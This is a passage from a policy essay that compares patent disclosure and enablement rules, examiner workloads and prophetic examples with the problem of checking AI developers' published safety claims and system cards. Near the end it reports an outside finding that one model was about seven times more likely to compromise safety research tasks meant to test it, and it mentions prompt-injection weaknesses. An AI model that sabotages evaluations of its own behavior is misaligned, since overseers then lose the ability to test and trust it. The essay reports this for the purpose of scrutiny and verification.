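Before 2015, applicants could usually escape the algorithm rule by leaving out the word "means". If an inventor claimed "means for calculating an alarm limit", courts limited the claim to the algorithm in the specification. But if she claimed "a computer programmed to calculate an alarm limit", courts treated the computer as the structure, and the claim covered every program that calculated an alarm limit. Under *Fonar*, she also did not have to disclose much about her own program.

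In 2013, Lemley, a Stanford law professor and practicing lawyer, complained that software patents claimed results instead of methods. He argued that mentioning a computer does nothing to narrow a software claim, because all software runs on computers. It is like claiming "means for flying" and adding that the means must be man-made. He acknowledged that he had represented companies sued over three of the claims he used as examples.

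He also argued that no other field would allow patents that claim results. Drug companies claim the drug they invented, and others may look for a different one. They do not claim "an arrangement of atoms that cures cancer" and sue everyone whose drug does that.

The comparison makes drug patents look a little better than they are. Amgen obtained its functional antibody patents a year after Lemley's article appeared and kept them until 2023. Teva's functional claim to a headache treatment still stands. Lemley acknowledged in a footnote that some drug patents contain functional wording, but he thought courts would uphold it only alongside real structural limits. Amgen's defeat supports that view, but Teva's victory is harder to reconcile with it.

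Lemley estimated that there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of functional software patents. He cites better evidence from Colleen Chien and Aashish Karkhanis, who studied litigated patents. They estimated that functional claims appeared in all the software patents asserted by patent trolls (companies that make their money by suing over patents) and in half of the others. In 40% of the patents with functional claims, even the specification contained only functional descriptions. Litigated patents are not typical, so these shares may not hold for software patents in general.

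Lemley's remedy required only a new reading of an old statute, not a new law, so it would also apply to existing patents. Courts would ask whether a claim actually names a structure, whatever its wording, and would limit functional software claims to the algorithm the patent discloses and its equivalents.

### Objections to Lemley's remedy

Some critics think the distinction between a function and a way of performing it doesn't hold for software. Kevin Collins argues that software inventions are purely functional, and Kip Werking argues that algorithms consist of functions. If Werking is right, requiring an algorithm only makes the inventor replace one large function with a list of smaller ones.

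Lemley replies that a chair's "seat" is also defined partly by what people do with it, and nobody has trouble recognizing one. Programmers likewise know that quicksort is one way of sorting a list, so its inventor could claim sorting by quicksort but not sorting in general.

Quicksort is a convenient example because programmers already know it by name and agree on what it is. With a new algorithm, someone has to decide how detailed the description must be, and Lemley admits that courts will disagree about this, as they already have. In one case, the Federal Circuit rejected flowcharts because they only described the function further. In another, it decided that the structure behind a "system memory means" was a system memory. The algorithm rule survives Werking's objection, but the objection shows where people will try to get around the rule.

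A patentee might also say that the function itself was her invention. The first person to think of a spreadsheet, for instance, might have found the programming easy and the idea hard. Lemley accepts that this is sometimes true, but his answer to inventors who lose out is "too bad", because patents exist to benefit society. That policy judgment depends on evidence that competition produces more software innovation than monopoly does. His Google example is more persuasive. Google performed the same function as earlier search engines but did it better, so a patent on that function could have let an inferior search engine block it.

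The most practical worry is that lawyers will adapt, as they did when they escaped section 112(f) by replacing "means" with "computer". They could now argue that every program with the same result is an "equivalent" of the patented one. Lemley thought this would rarely work, because courts read equivalents narrowly and exclude technology that appeared after the patent was granted.

Ghosh, in *Reforming Software Claiming*, was less confident that judges would keep enforcing limits on software claims, since the Federal Circuit had been divided over equivalents before. Ghosh wanted the patent office to lead the reform and expected software companies to resist it, because disclosing an algorithm means giving it up as a trade secret.

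In *Taking Functional Claiming Seriously*, Lemley later suggested that when a claim has no obvious structure, the examiner should ask the applicant to state on the record whether it falls under section 112(f). The applicant would then have to point to the structure, either in the specification if the claim falls under that section or in the claim itself if it doesn't. If the applicant couldn't, the examiner could reject the claim, or allow it with a written note that it covers only what the specification discloses. Anyone reading the file could then see the claim's limits without going to court.

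### Williamson v. Citrix

In 2015 the Federal Circuit adopted much of what Lemley wanted. Since 2004 it had applied a "strong" presumption that claims without the word "means" fall outside section 112(f). The full court abandoned that presumption in *Williamson v. Citrix Online, LLC*, blaming it for "a proliferation of functional claiming" free of the statute's limits. A weaker presumption remains, which a challenger can overcome by showing that skilled practitioners would not understand the claim's words as the name of a definite structure.

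The patent was for a virtual classroom, and one of its claims included a "distributed learning control module" that passed messages between the presenter and the audience and coordinated the streaming of data. The judges decided that "module" was a stand-in for "means", so they looked in the specification for an algorithm for the coordinating function. An inventor can give one as a formula, a flowchart or ordinary prose, and source code isn't required. The patent's owner could offer only descriptions of what the module did and pictures of the presenter's screen. Its expert testified that he would know exactly how to program the module. The judges ruled that his knowledge could not supply what the patent had left out, and that nine of the patent's 24 claims were invalid.

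*The Future of Functional Claiming Part 2* (Hines and Strickland, 2015) reviewed the first few months of rulings after *Williamson* and found mixed results. The only Federal Circuit decision by then, *Media Rights v. Capital One*, treated "compliance mechanism" as a functional term, while a few district court rulings had differing outcomes. This is some evidence that courts began to look beyond whether a claim used the word "means", but the review came too early to show whether inventors were disclosing more. Testing that would require comparing the specifications of software patents from before and after 2015.

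Hines and Strickland also noticed two side effects. The public may not know whether a word like "mechanism" limits a claim until a court rules on it, and a vague specification can occasionally help a patentee. If the patent itself doesn't help show that her term names a structure, she has to rely on dictionaries and experts. If the trial judge accepts this evidence, the appeals court has to defer to the judge's findings of fact. It would not defer to a ruling based on the patent alone.

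### Patents on AI inventions

The court in *Fonar* assumed that someone who knows what a program should do can write it. This is less true of a neural network, whose behavior comes from training on data. Rao and Hopfinger (2026) point out in *Disclosing the undisclosable* that networks with the same design can behave differently if they are trained on different data. Even running the same code on the same data twice can produce different models.

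In decision T 161/18 (2020), a European Patent Office board of appeal considered an application that lacked training data. The applicant wanted to patent a way of measuring how much blood the heart pumps, using a neural network to convert a blood pressure curve taken at, for example, the arm into the pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The applicant specified only that the training data should cover patients of varied age, sex, build and health. The board held that a skilled practitioner could not reproduce the invention from this, because the applicant had neither explained which data were suitable nor supplied a single suitable dataset. The board also declined to credit the network with any special technical benefit, because the applicant had not explained how to train it to produce one.

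Rao and Hopfinger, both patent lawyers, describe three decisions by the US Patent Trial and Appeal Board. They chose the cases because they were instructive, so the decisions do not show how often AI patent applications fail.

The applicants in *Ex parte Kirti* (2021) claimed a machine learning model that sorts users into groups. They disclosed the kind of model, the training method, the inputs and the desired outputs, but no particular algorithm. The board accepted this because any of several well-known models would do. In *Ex parte Allen* (2021), however, the board held that the applicants had described only the result they wanted. Their invention scored a patient's medications to decide which to remove from a list. The scoring was the new part, but the specification did not explain how to calculate or compare the scores, and it left their weights to an expert, to machine learning "or the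 like".

Both of those decisions concerned written description, but *Ex parte Lev* (2024) concerned enablement, and the board was stricter still. The applicants had a method for spotting anomalies with a generative adversarial network, a well-known design in which two networks train against each other. They argued that they needed to explain only their new way of handling the data. The board disagreed, even though a Google Scholar search returned more than 10,000 results for such networks. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the network's layout, its parameters and the loss function, which measures error during training. The specification also had no working examples.

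*Lev* and T 161/18 both concern what a reader needs to rebuild a neural network. Neither tribunal thought it was enough to describe what the network should achieve, even though experts knew a great deal about neural networks in general.

### Striking out or reading down

The history of functional claims shows two ways a disclosure rule could handle a claim broader than the disclosure behind it. An official can strike the claim out, as the Supreme Court did with Walker's, or read it down, which means enforcing it only as far as the disclosure goes. Under Section 112(f), courts read a claim down when the specification describes a way to perform the claimed function. Aristocrat's patent contained no algorithm, so the court had to strike its claims out.

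American courts do not generally narrow other claims this way. In *Williamson*, the trial judge limited some of the remaining claims to a classroom display with a map of the participants, like the seating chart in the specification. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling because the claims did not mention a map and the patent described one only as a preferred version.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no serious help to people trying to build biological weapons, and its evidence is a test of one version of the model on 500 prompts. A regulator could make the developer withdraw the claim, or could read it down, narrowing it to the statement that this version gave no serious help on those 500 prompts. Reading the claim down preserves the test result, which may be useful even if it falls well short of the original claim.

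However, reading down works less well for safety claims if it happens only after a dispute. A patent's scope matters most when its owner sues someone, and lawyers then work it out in court. A hospital choosing a model relies on the claim as worded in the system card. If a regulator privately reads that claim more narrowly, the hospital won't know, so the developer would have to publish the narrower wording.

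Reading down is also a weak deterrent, because a developer loses little if a regulator only cuts an exaggerated claim back to the evidence. Striking out gives developers a reason to write the narrower claim in the first place, but it is harsh on a developer that ran a good test and described it a bit too generously.

Much as section 112(f) does for patents, a rule for AI safety claims could let a regulator narrow a claim with real evidence behind it to what that evidence supports, and reject one that rests only on a phrase like "appropriate safeguards". The regulator would also need a rule about equivalents to settle whether a claim about one version of a model still covers the next update.

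## How well does the requirement work in practice at patent offices?

*Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001) estimates that at most about 2% of patents lead to a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2% go to trial. For nearly all the others, the examiner is the only official who checks whether the specification enables the claims. The requirement therefore works only if examiners catch claims that the specification doesn't enable, and if readers can reproduce the inventions from the granted patents.

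### How an examiner works

The USPTO had 8,944 examiners when Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed its work in GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025). An examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, spread over several years. In that time she reads it, searches for earlier patents and publications that might show the invention is old or obvious, writes a rejection, answers the applicant's arguments and often interviews the applicant's lawyer. This account comes from Frakes and Wasserman (2017), two law professors, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

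The hours allotted per application depend on the field and the examiner's pay grade. Artificial intelligence is among the fields with the most time. A junior examiner there gets 45.1 hours and a senior one 23.4, compared with 19.7 and 10.2 in compound tools. Frakes and Wasserman report that these allowances had barely changed since 1976, apart from two extra hours per application in 2010.

Examiners don't run experiments, so if a chemist writes that her glue holds at high temperatures, nobody at the patent office tests it. The office can ask for a working model, but ordinarily does so only for perpetual motion machines.

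By law, an examiner must also presume that an application meets the requirements, and must grant the patent unless she can give reasons for rejecting it. Granting a patent requires almost no explanation, so an examiner who runs out of time will tend to grant a bad patent rather than reject a good one.

Other incentives also favor granting patents. Lemley noted that an applicant could refile after a "final" rejection as often as she liked, so the only sure way to get rid of a persistent applicant was to give her a patent. The office also has a financial interest in granting patents. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination, and that it makes up the difference largely from fees it collects only on granted patents.

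### What happens when examiners have less time

When the office promotes an examiner to a higher pay grade, it expects her to finish each application in 10 to 15% less time. Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012. Using staff rosters obtained through freedom of information requests, they followed about 9,000 examiners over their careers. Supervisors assign applications within a field more or less at random, so a newly promoted examiner should see the same mix of good and bad applications as before.

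Examiners granted more patents after each promotion. When they reached the senior grade, they had about half as much time per application as they'd had at the junior grade, and their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher. Controlling for years of experience cut the difference to about 10 points. Promoted examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier patents and publications cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less.

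Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents to judge whether the additional patents were bad ones. The applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Patents that senior examiners granted were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded at both foreign offices than those granted at the junior grade.

Grant rates seem to rise after promotion because examiners have less time per application, rather than because they get lazier under lighter supervision. The rates also rose after early promotions that brought no formal change in supervision. Among examiners who stayed at one grade for long enough, grant rates eventually drifted down, then jumped again at the next promotion, which suggests that examiners learned to cope with one workload and then received a heavier one.

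Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, studied nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and found that an application's outcome depends partly on who examines it. Examiners with at least eight years' experience had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than newcomers in the same field. The applications they granted were also 13 percentage points more likely to have had no earlier rejection.

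Lemley and Sampat's comparison with the European Patent Office makes it less likely that experienced examiners are just better at recognizing good inventions. Experienced and new examiners were about equally likely to grant applications that the European office had granted, but experienced examiners were more likely to grant those it had rejected. Frakes and Wasserman attribute much of this pattern to promotions and to differences between generations of examiners, rather than to experience itself.

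By contrast, *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, 2003) found no evidence that an examiner's experience or workload affected whether the Federal Circuit later held patents the examiner had granted invalid. However, the patents that reach an appeals court are a small and unusual group that excludes weak patents nobody contests.

### What the examination studies leave out

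Most of this evidence concerns whether inventions are new and not obvious. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners objected to the disclosure in 35% of applications and objected that the invention was obvious in 72%. The 35% combines objections about enablement, written description and indefiniteness, so it doesn't show how often examiners raised enablement.

When examiners had less time, they made fewer obviousness rejections but no fewer objections to disclosure. An examiner can judge disclosure mostly by reading the application, whereas an obviousness rejection requires a search and a careful comparison with what she finds. So the enablement check may be robust to time pressure.

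A less comforting explanation is that the check is too shallow for extra time to help. Without a laboratory, an examiner with 40 hours may be hardly better than one with 20 at telling whether a patent's instructions work. The data fit both explanations. To choose between them, someone would have to try to make a sample of patented inventions and count the failures, which none of these studies did.

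### Is it worth checking more carefully?

Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office was right not to examine applications more thoroughly. He estimated that owners license for royalties or litigate only about 5% of patents, so most of the extra effort would go to patents that owners never use in either way. He thought it was cheaper to let bad patents through and have courts examine the few that people litigate. He called this "rational ignorance", economists' term for not gathering information that costs more than it is worth.

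He supported this with a rough calculation of the effect of doubling examination time from 18 hours to 36. He assumed that the cost of a typical application would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, partly because applicants' lawyers would have more objections to answer. Across all applications, the increase came to $1.52 billion a year. He also assumed that the office would issue 10% fewer patents, saving 10% of the $2.62 billion spent each year on patent lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million.

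The second assumption was a guess, so Lemley tried a much more favorable one. Courts that reached a final judgment on validity had held 46% of the patents invalid. Even if the extra hours eliminated that whole share, the savings would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost.

Frakes and Wasserman's *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) replaced several of Lemley's guesses with estimates from their data and reached the opposite conclusion.

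| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Reduction in litigation | 10% | 44% |
| Annual cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Annual savings | $262 million | $904 million |

The costs differ because Lemley included applicants' legal fees, while Frakes and Wasserman counted only the cost of employing examiners, about $1,500 per application. They expected more careful examiners to need fewer rounds of correspondence with applicants, and $301 million of their savings comes from the resulting drop in legal fees.

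Their conclusion depends on that $301 million. Without it, the savings would be $603 million, slightly less than the cost. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, noted this in her review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and asked whether the office could hire enough good examiners. But Frakes and Wasserman also left out the harm that invalid patents do to later inventors and to customers, who pay higher prices. Including it would strengthen their case, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has a good figure for it.

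Lemley later put less emphasis on the budget, and in *Fixing the Patent Office* (2012) recommended changing the incentives of applicants and examiners instead of simply spending more money.

### Can readers reproduce what patents describe?

Janet Freilich, a law professor, graded the experiments in 500 life-science patents against the journal *Nature*'s standards for its authors. As many as 90% fell short, and she concluded that they probably could not be reproduced. In *The Replicability Crisis in Patent Law* (2020), she argues that the law treats patents as descriptions of finished inventions when they often contain early, unproven results.

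Freilich graded the written reports and did not repeat the experiments. A chemist can describe a good experiment badly, and patent law has never required an inventor to meet a journal's standards. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence that patents leave out information a careful reader would want than that 90% of the inventions fail. Scientists have also had trouble repeating published research, so patents may not be unusually bad.

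She doesn't think patent law can solve the problem. Her proposals include making it easier to invalidate patents on things that don't work and getting owners to disclose data they collect after filing. Sherkow (2017), in *Patent Law's Reproducibility Paradox*, puts more of the blame on the law. He argues that difficulties in applying the enablement doctrine hinder reproducible disclosure and may even discourage it.

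Some patents include "prophetic examples", which describe experiments the inventors haven't done and the results they expect. The USPTO formally recognized the practice in 1981. Both the office and the Federal Circuit accept these examples, which count for nearly as much as real data in showing that a patent is valid, according to *Freilich on Prophetic Examples* (2019).

The main safeguard is that an inventor must not describe a predicted result in the past tense. A chemist who writes "the resin was heated to 80 degrees and the joint held" is reporting an experiment, but if she writes "the resin is heated to 80 degrees and the joint holds", she may be making a prediction.

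Freilich used this rule to search 2,214,551 chemistry and biology patents and applications containing over 12 million examples. According to her summary in *Fictitious Data, Real Patents* (Fordham Law News), at least 17% of the examples in patents issued between 1976 and 2017 were prophetic, and at least 24% of the patents with examples included at least one prophetic example.

Allowing prophetic examples can be reasonable when they are small variations on real experiments. If the chemist has tested her glue at 5% and 7% hardener, a skilled reader can probably trust her prediction for 6%, and making her test every variation would delay publication for little benefit. But many prophetic examples seem to be entirely hypothetical.

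Unlike patent lawyers, scientists often don't know the tense rule. Freilich and Ouellette looked at scientific papers that cited patents and found that many authors didn't seem to distinguish real experiments from prophetic ones, according to Discover's *Scientists Are Citing Patents for Things That Don't Actually Exist*. They proposed that the patent office require inventors to label prophetic examples clearly. Scientists who learn that patents can include prophetic examples generally call the practice bizarre, according to Written Description's *Freilich & Ouellette* (2019), a blog post on the proposal.

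Ouellette has surveyed researchers, mainly in nanotechnology, about whether they read patents and what they get from them. Many found useful technical information, but many also doubted that they could recreate the invention from the patent alone, which the enablement rule is supposed to make possible.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, and the company later told investors and patients that its machines could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. In the company's first year, she applied for a patent on a wearable device that would monitor a patient's blood and release drugs when needed. The USPTO granted that patent in 2007, and the company later received many more.

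In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. Federal inspectors found serious problems in its California laboratory, and the company voided two years of results from its own devices. It closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

The company's collapse doesn't prove that its patents were invalid. An inventor doesn't need a commercially viable product to get a patent, and a patent on a cartridge for small blood samples could be valid even if the company's test results were unreliable. But no examiner had checked whether the machines worked, as an investor might have assumed from the patents.

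Former employees, a reporter and government inspectors exposed the problem. They knew what happened inside the laboratory, which nobody could have learned from the patents. The patents remained in force after the company closed, and in 2020 their new owner used two of them to sue BioFire, which was developing a Covid test. After a public outcry, the owner offered free licenses for Covid tests.

### Who can challenge a granted patent

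A challenger can get an examiner's mistake corrected later, but many of the procedures for doing so don't allow arguments about enablement. In the best known, inter partes review, almost anyone except the owner can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to reconsider a granted patent. The challenger may argue only that the invention was old or obvious, and only on the basis of earlier patents and printed publications. Ex parte reexamination, an older procedure in which an examiner takes a second look at the patent, has a similar limit.

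This helps explain Eli Lilly's awkward reversal in its dispute with Teva. Lilly first challenged Teva's patents through inter partes review, where it could not argue that Teva had taught too little, so it argued that the antibodies were already well known.

Challengers can contest enablement in post-grant review, as Galderma did against Medytox's claim to a responder rate of 50% or more. But they have to file within nine months of the grant, and a company may not notice a patent, or have reason to care about it, until it tries to develop a competing product years later.

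After those nine months, enablement is mostly challenged in court. The challenger needs clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the board applies, and must be in a real dispute with the patent owner, usually because the owner has sued or threatened to. A scientist who tries a patented recipe and finds it doesn't work has no standing to sue on that ground alone.

In Europe, anyone can oppose a patent for insufficient disclosure within nine months of its grant. The French group Inf'OGM, which monitors genetically modified organisms, describes a patent that relied on a single hypothetical example of how to produce an antibody. The European Patent Office accepted that one such example could be enough in theory. But the owner couldn't show that this one was enough, so the office revoked the patent.

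### The patent office in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits of the USPTO suggest that time pressure is still a problem. GAO held focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, who said they put the number of applications they finish ahead of the quality of their reviews. GAO had heard the same in 2016. It also found that the office didn't track whether its efforts to support examiners helped. The focus groups included only a small share of the nearly 9,000 examiners, but their account fits Frakes and Wasserman's much larger dataset.

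The US patent office has reviewers who check examiners' work. But the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that the patent office's technology centers, which supervise examiners, didn't consistently correct the errors these reviewers identified. The audit covered continuing applications, which build on earlier filings.

Meanwhile, the office has been trying to reduce its backlog, which reached 838,000 applications in January 2025. It had made progress by November 2026, but GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026) warned that the effort put examination quality and examiner retention at risk. Heavier workloads may have led more examiners to leave, according to MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention*.

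Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Agents could free up a lot of time for searching and reading, but examiners would still have only the applicant's account of what happened in the laboratory unless the office also changed what evidence it asks for.

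Review of granted patents has also become harder to get. At a congressional hearing, several lawmakers were concerned that the office was refusing more requests for patent reviews, according to Law360's *USPTO Policies Spur Reps To Float Conditions On Fee Power*. Lemley's argument for light examination assumes that someone can later look properly at the patents that turn out to matter, so it weakens as there are fewer chances to do that.

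### Lessons for an office that checks AI safety claims

Lemley's argument is much weaker for safety claims about leading AI models. Most patents never matter to anyone, but millions of people may start using a new model on the day its developer publishes the system card. If the claims in the card were false, there might be no lawsuit, or the harm might already have happened by the time there was one.

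There are also far fewer system cards than patent applications. Lemley imagined spending 1,000 hours on every application to show that perfect examination was unaffordable. If AI developers published 50 important system cards a year and an office spent 1,000 hours on each, the work would take 50,000 hours, less than 1% of the roughly 7.7 million that US patent examiners spend in a year. The office would need expensive specialists, but the workload would be manageable.

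Nineteen hours would not be enough to check a system card with 40 safety claims. Each claim would get less than half an hour, including the time to read the evidence and argue with the developer. Research papers are different because there are so many of them. An office that tried to check every safety claim in every paper would face Lemley's problem, and would do better to concentrate on the claims that buyers or regulators rely on.

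An AI office could also run the tests itself, which patent examiners can't do. Repeating a chemistry experiment takes a laboratory and perhaps months of work, but an office with access to the model and the test materials could re-run many safety tests on a computer. Without that access, it would be judging a description, as the examiners of Theranos's patents did. The office should also make developers label any result they predicted or extrapolated rather than measured, because the verb tense that patents use to mark the difference is too subtle for readers such as hospital administrators.

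The burden of proof would matter as much as how much time examiners have. Patent examiners must justify a refusal but hardly need to justify a grant, so time pressure leads them to grant more patents. If an AI office had to accept every safety claim it couldn't refute, developers would benefit whenever it was short of staff. Requiring developers to show that their evidence supports the claim would reverse this, though an overworked office might then delay good claims. The office's income also shouldn't depend on how many claims it approves.

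An office that reviews AI safety claims could estimate how often it wrongly accepts them by having a separate team re-run the tests for a random sample of accepted claims. Ouellette wanted the USPTO to evaluate its reforms more rigorously, for instance by randomizing which applicants enter its pilot programs. A new office could plan for such evaluation from the start, before anyone had a reputation to protect.

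An enablement requirement for AI safety claims would also need to let the people affected by those claims challenge them. Almost anyone can ask the US patent office for an inter partes review, but not on enablement grounds. Courts will consider enablement, but only in a dispute with the patent's owner. A researcher who finds that a model's safeguards fail, or a hospital that relied on them, is unlikely to be the developer's competitor. Either should be able to challenge the safety claim without waiting for a lawsuit, for as long as people are using the model.

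## How many published AI safety claims can outsiders check?

Outsiders can probably check only a minority of the safety claims that AI developers publish. Two audits from 2026 counted claims directly. One found that 21% were verifiable. The other found that 38% were well supported overall, but only 26% of safety claims were. Other researchers have graded test results, system cards and whole companies, and also found large gaps.

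All of these audits assessed documents rather than re-running tests, much as Janet Freilich graded the write-ups of experiments in patents. A claim that passes such an audit might still fail when someone tries to repeat the test.

### Two audits of published claims

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury assessed whether a reader could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. Thirteen of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable on Chaudhury's six-part checklist. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what the developer used for testing.

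Chaudhury presented this as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. It averages about four claims per document, while a long system card contains dozens, so the result depends heavily on which claims Chaudhury picked. Reversing five of the 61 judgments could have lowered the result to 13% or raised it to 30%. The sample also mixes safety claims with claims about performance and reliability.

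In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims were about safety, evaluation and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a project that runs many models through the same tests.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
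|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule repeatedly drew random samples from the 412 claims and estimated that 33.5% to 42.8% of claims overall are well supported. That range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that another grader would be stricter. The sample also may not represent the claims that regulators care about most. HELM's reports come from outside testers, and Hugging Face hosts many small models, so the 68 cards may not resemble the system cards of leading developers. The gap between safety claims and the rest is more informative than the percentage for either group, because Mahule graded them all on the same scale.

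### Tests for chemical and biological weapons

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three system cards from the first half of 2025 in much more detail. The cards covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked only at standardized tests (benchmarks) of knowledge and skills that could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They checked the cards' account of each test against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write.

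At least one card gave some or all of the required information for 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, and at least one gave all of it for eight of those 16. No card even partly met the other seven. The counts for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 on its best test, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19 on its best.

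In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model with its earlier models and gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the other three (though one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test). Readers of the model card could see that the model had improved, but not that its scores were already comparable to experts'.

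The grading was fairly careful. Two analysts assessed most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements together, and they invited the companies to object. But they deliberately picked developers that disclosed a lot, so other developers' cards from the time were probably worse. The three models are also out of date.

### Why claims can't be checked

Some claims are too vague to test. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI calling Astra its "most aligned model". That phrase alone gives an outsider nothing to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more generally that AI companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

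A developer can also report a precise score but be vague about what it means. None of the three cards that Reed and colleagues studied stated concretely which results would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results into a higher or lower overall risk. An outsider could repeat all the tests and still not know whether the results supported the claim.

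Other claims are specific, but the developer doesn't say how it ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked a public database of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models for two basic settings: temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, it checked for two more. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method.

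For GPT-5, 202 of 213 results were reported without at least one basic setting. Only 27 of the 213 came from OpenAI, so outside testers produced at least 175 of the incomplete results. But on 180 pairs of models and tests that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6% on average.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The database is a community collection, partly scraped from leaderboards, and a blank may mean only that nobody copied the setting from the original document. The zero for developers across 180 pairs seems to be at least partly due to how people collected the results. Still, differences in setup can matter a lot. Three organizations tested GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and got scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues think differences in setup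 are the likely reason.

A developer may describe its procedure but withhold the prompts or the scoring rules. One of Anthropic's tests for Claude 4 used 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. None of the three developers published a sample question from any of the tests. Reed and colleagues thought one question with the sensitive parts removed would have helped.

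An outsider who has all the test materials still needs the model that the developer tested. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that outsiders can't confirm that the system they are using is the one that was tested, or that the testing record is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose components often have hash values, short codes computed from their contents that reveal any change.

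### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card

All of these problems come up in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as two configurations of one new model. Anthropic offered only Fable 5 to the public.

Anthropic announced that, in its own automated assessment, Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior, such as deception or helping users misuse the model, was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. It inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable, but it is a prediction, like the prophetic examples in patents.

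*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers did not test the models themselves. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some of these depended on internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on large computing budgets or on settings that Anthropic doesn't offer the public.

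Internal tools can greatly change a model's test score. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Fable 5 scored 29.8% under a strict standard on a test of 100 tasks involving PDF documents. It scored 72.7% with an internal harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, and 87.6% with Python tools. The test measured office skills, but the same gap on a test of weapons knowledge could lead an outsider without the harness to greatly underestimate how dangerous the model is.

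Outsiders could still run public tests on Fable 5, and several groups did, but its safeguards complicated the results. When a safeguard flagged a question, the model refused to answer or handed it to Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, testers had to search the logs to see which model had answered, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Each group had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the whole product, including refusals and answers from Opus 4.8. Simula also criticized a background safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A tester who triggered it might get a lower score than Anthropic's without knowing why.

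Only testers to whom Anthropic gave access could examine Mythos 5. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test its behavior. Anthropic published this result in its own card and also reported that the new model was worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in the text a model reads. Simula's reviewers thought Anthropic had quietly put these setbacks beneath a reassuring headline. They may be right, but readers can't judge from a sevenfold increase whether "low" was misleading without knowing how often the behavior happened.

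When Simula published its review, outsiders couldn't repeat anything, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export control order.

In June 2026, Anthropic also corrected the card itself, admitting that it had described a grading change for one test, BenchCAD, that it hadn't used for the published scores. An outsider who followed the original description would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic. On the same day, Anthropic corrected its summary of the model's alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. For the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Outsiders can check a change like that only if the developer has defined the boundary between "very low" and "low".

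Simula found similar weaknesses in the cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its model compared with competitors' models. It also gave more about contamination (a model seeing test questions during training), although it had stopped disclosing some details.

### Results that outsiders have checked

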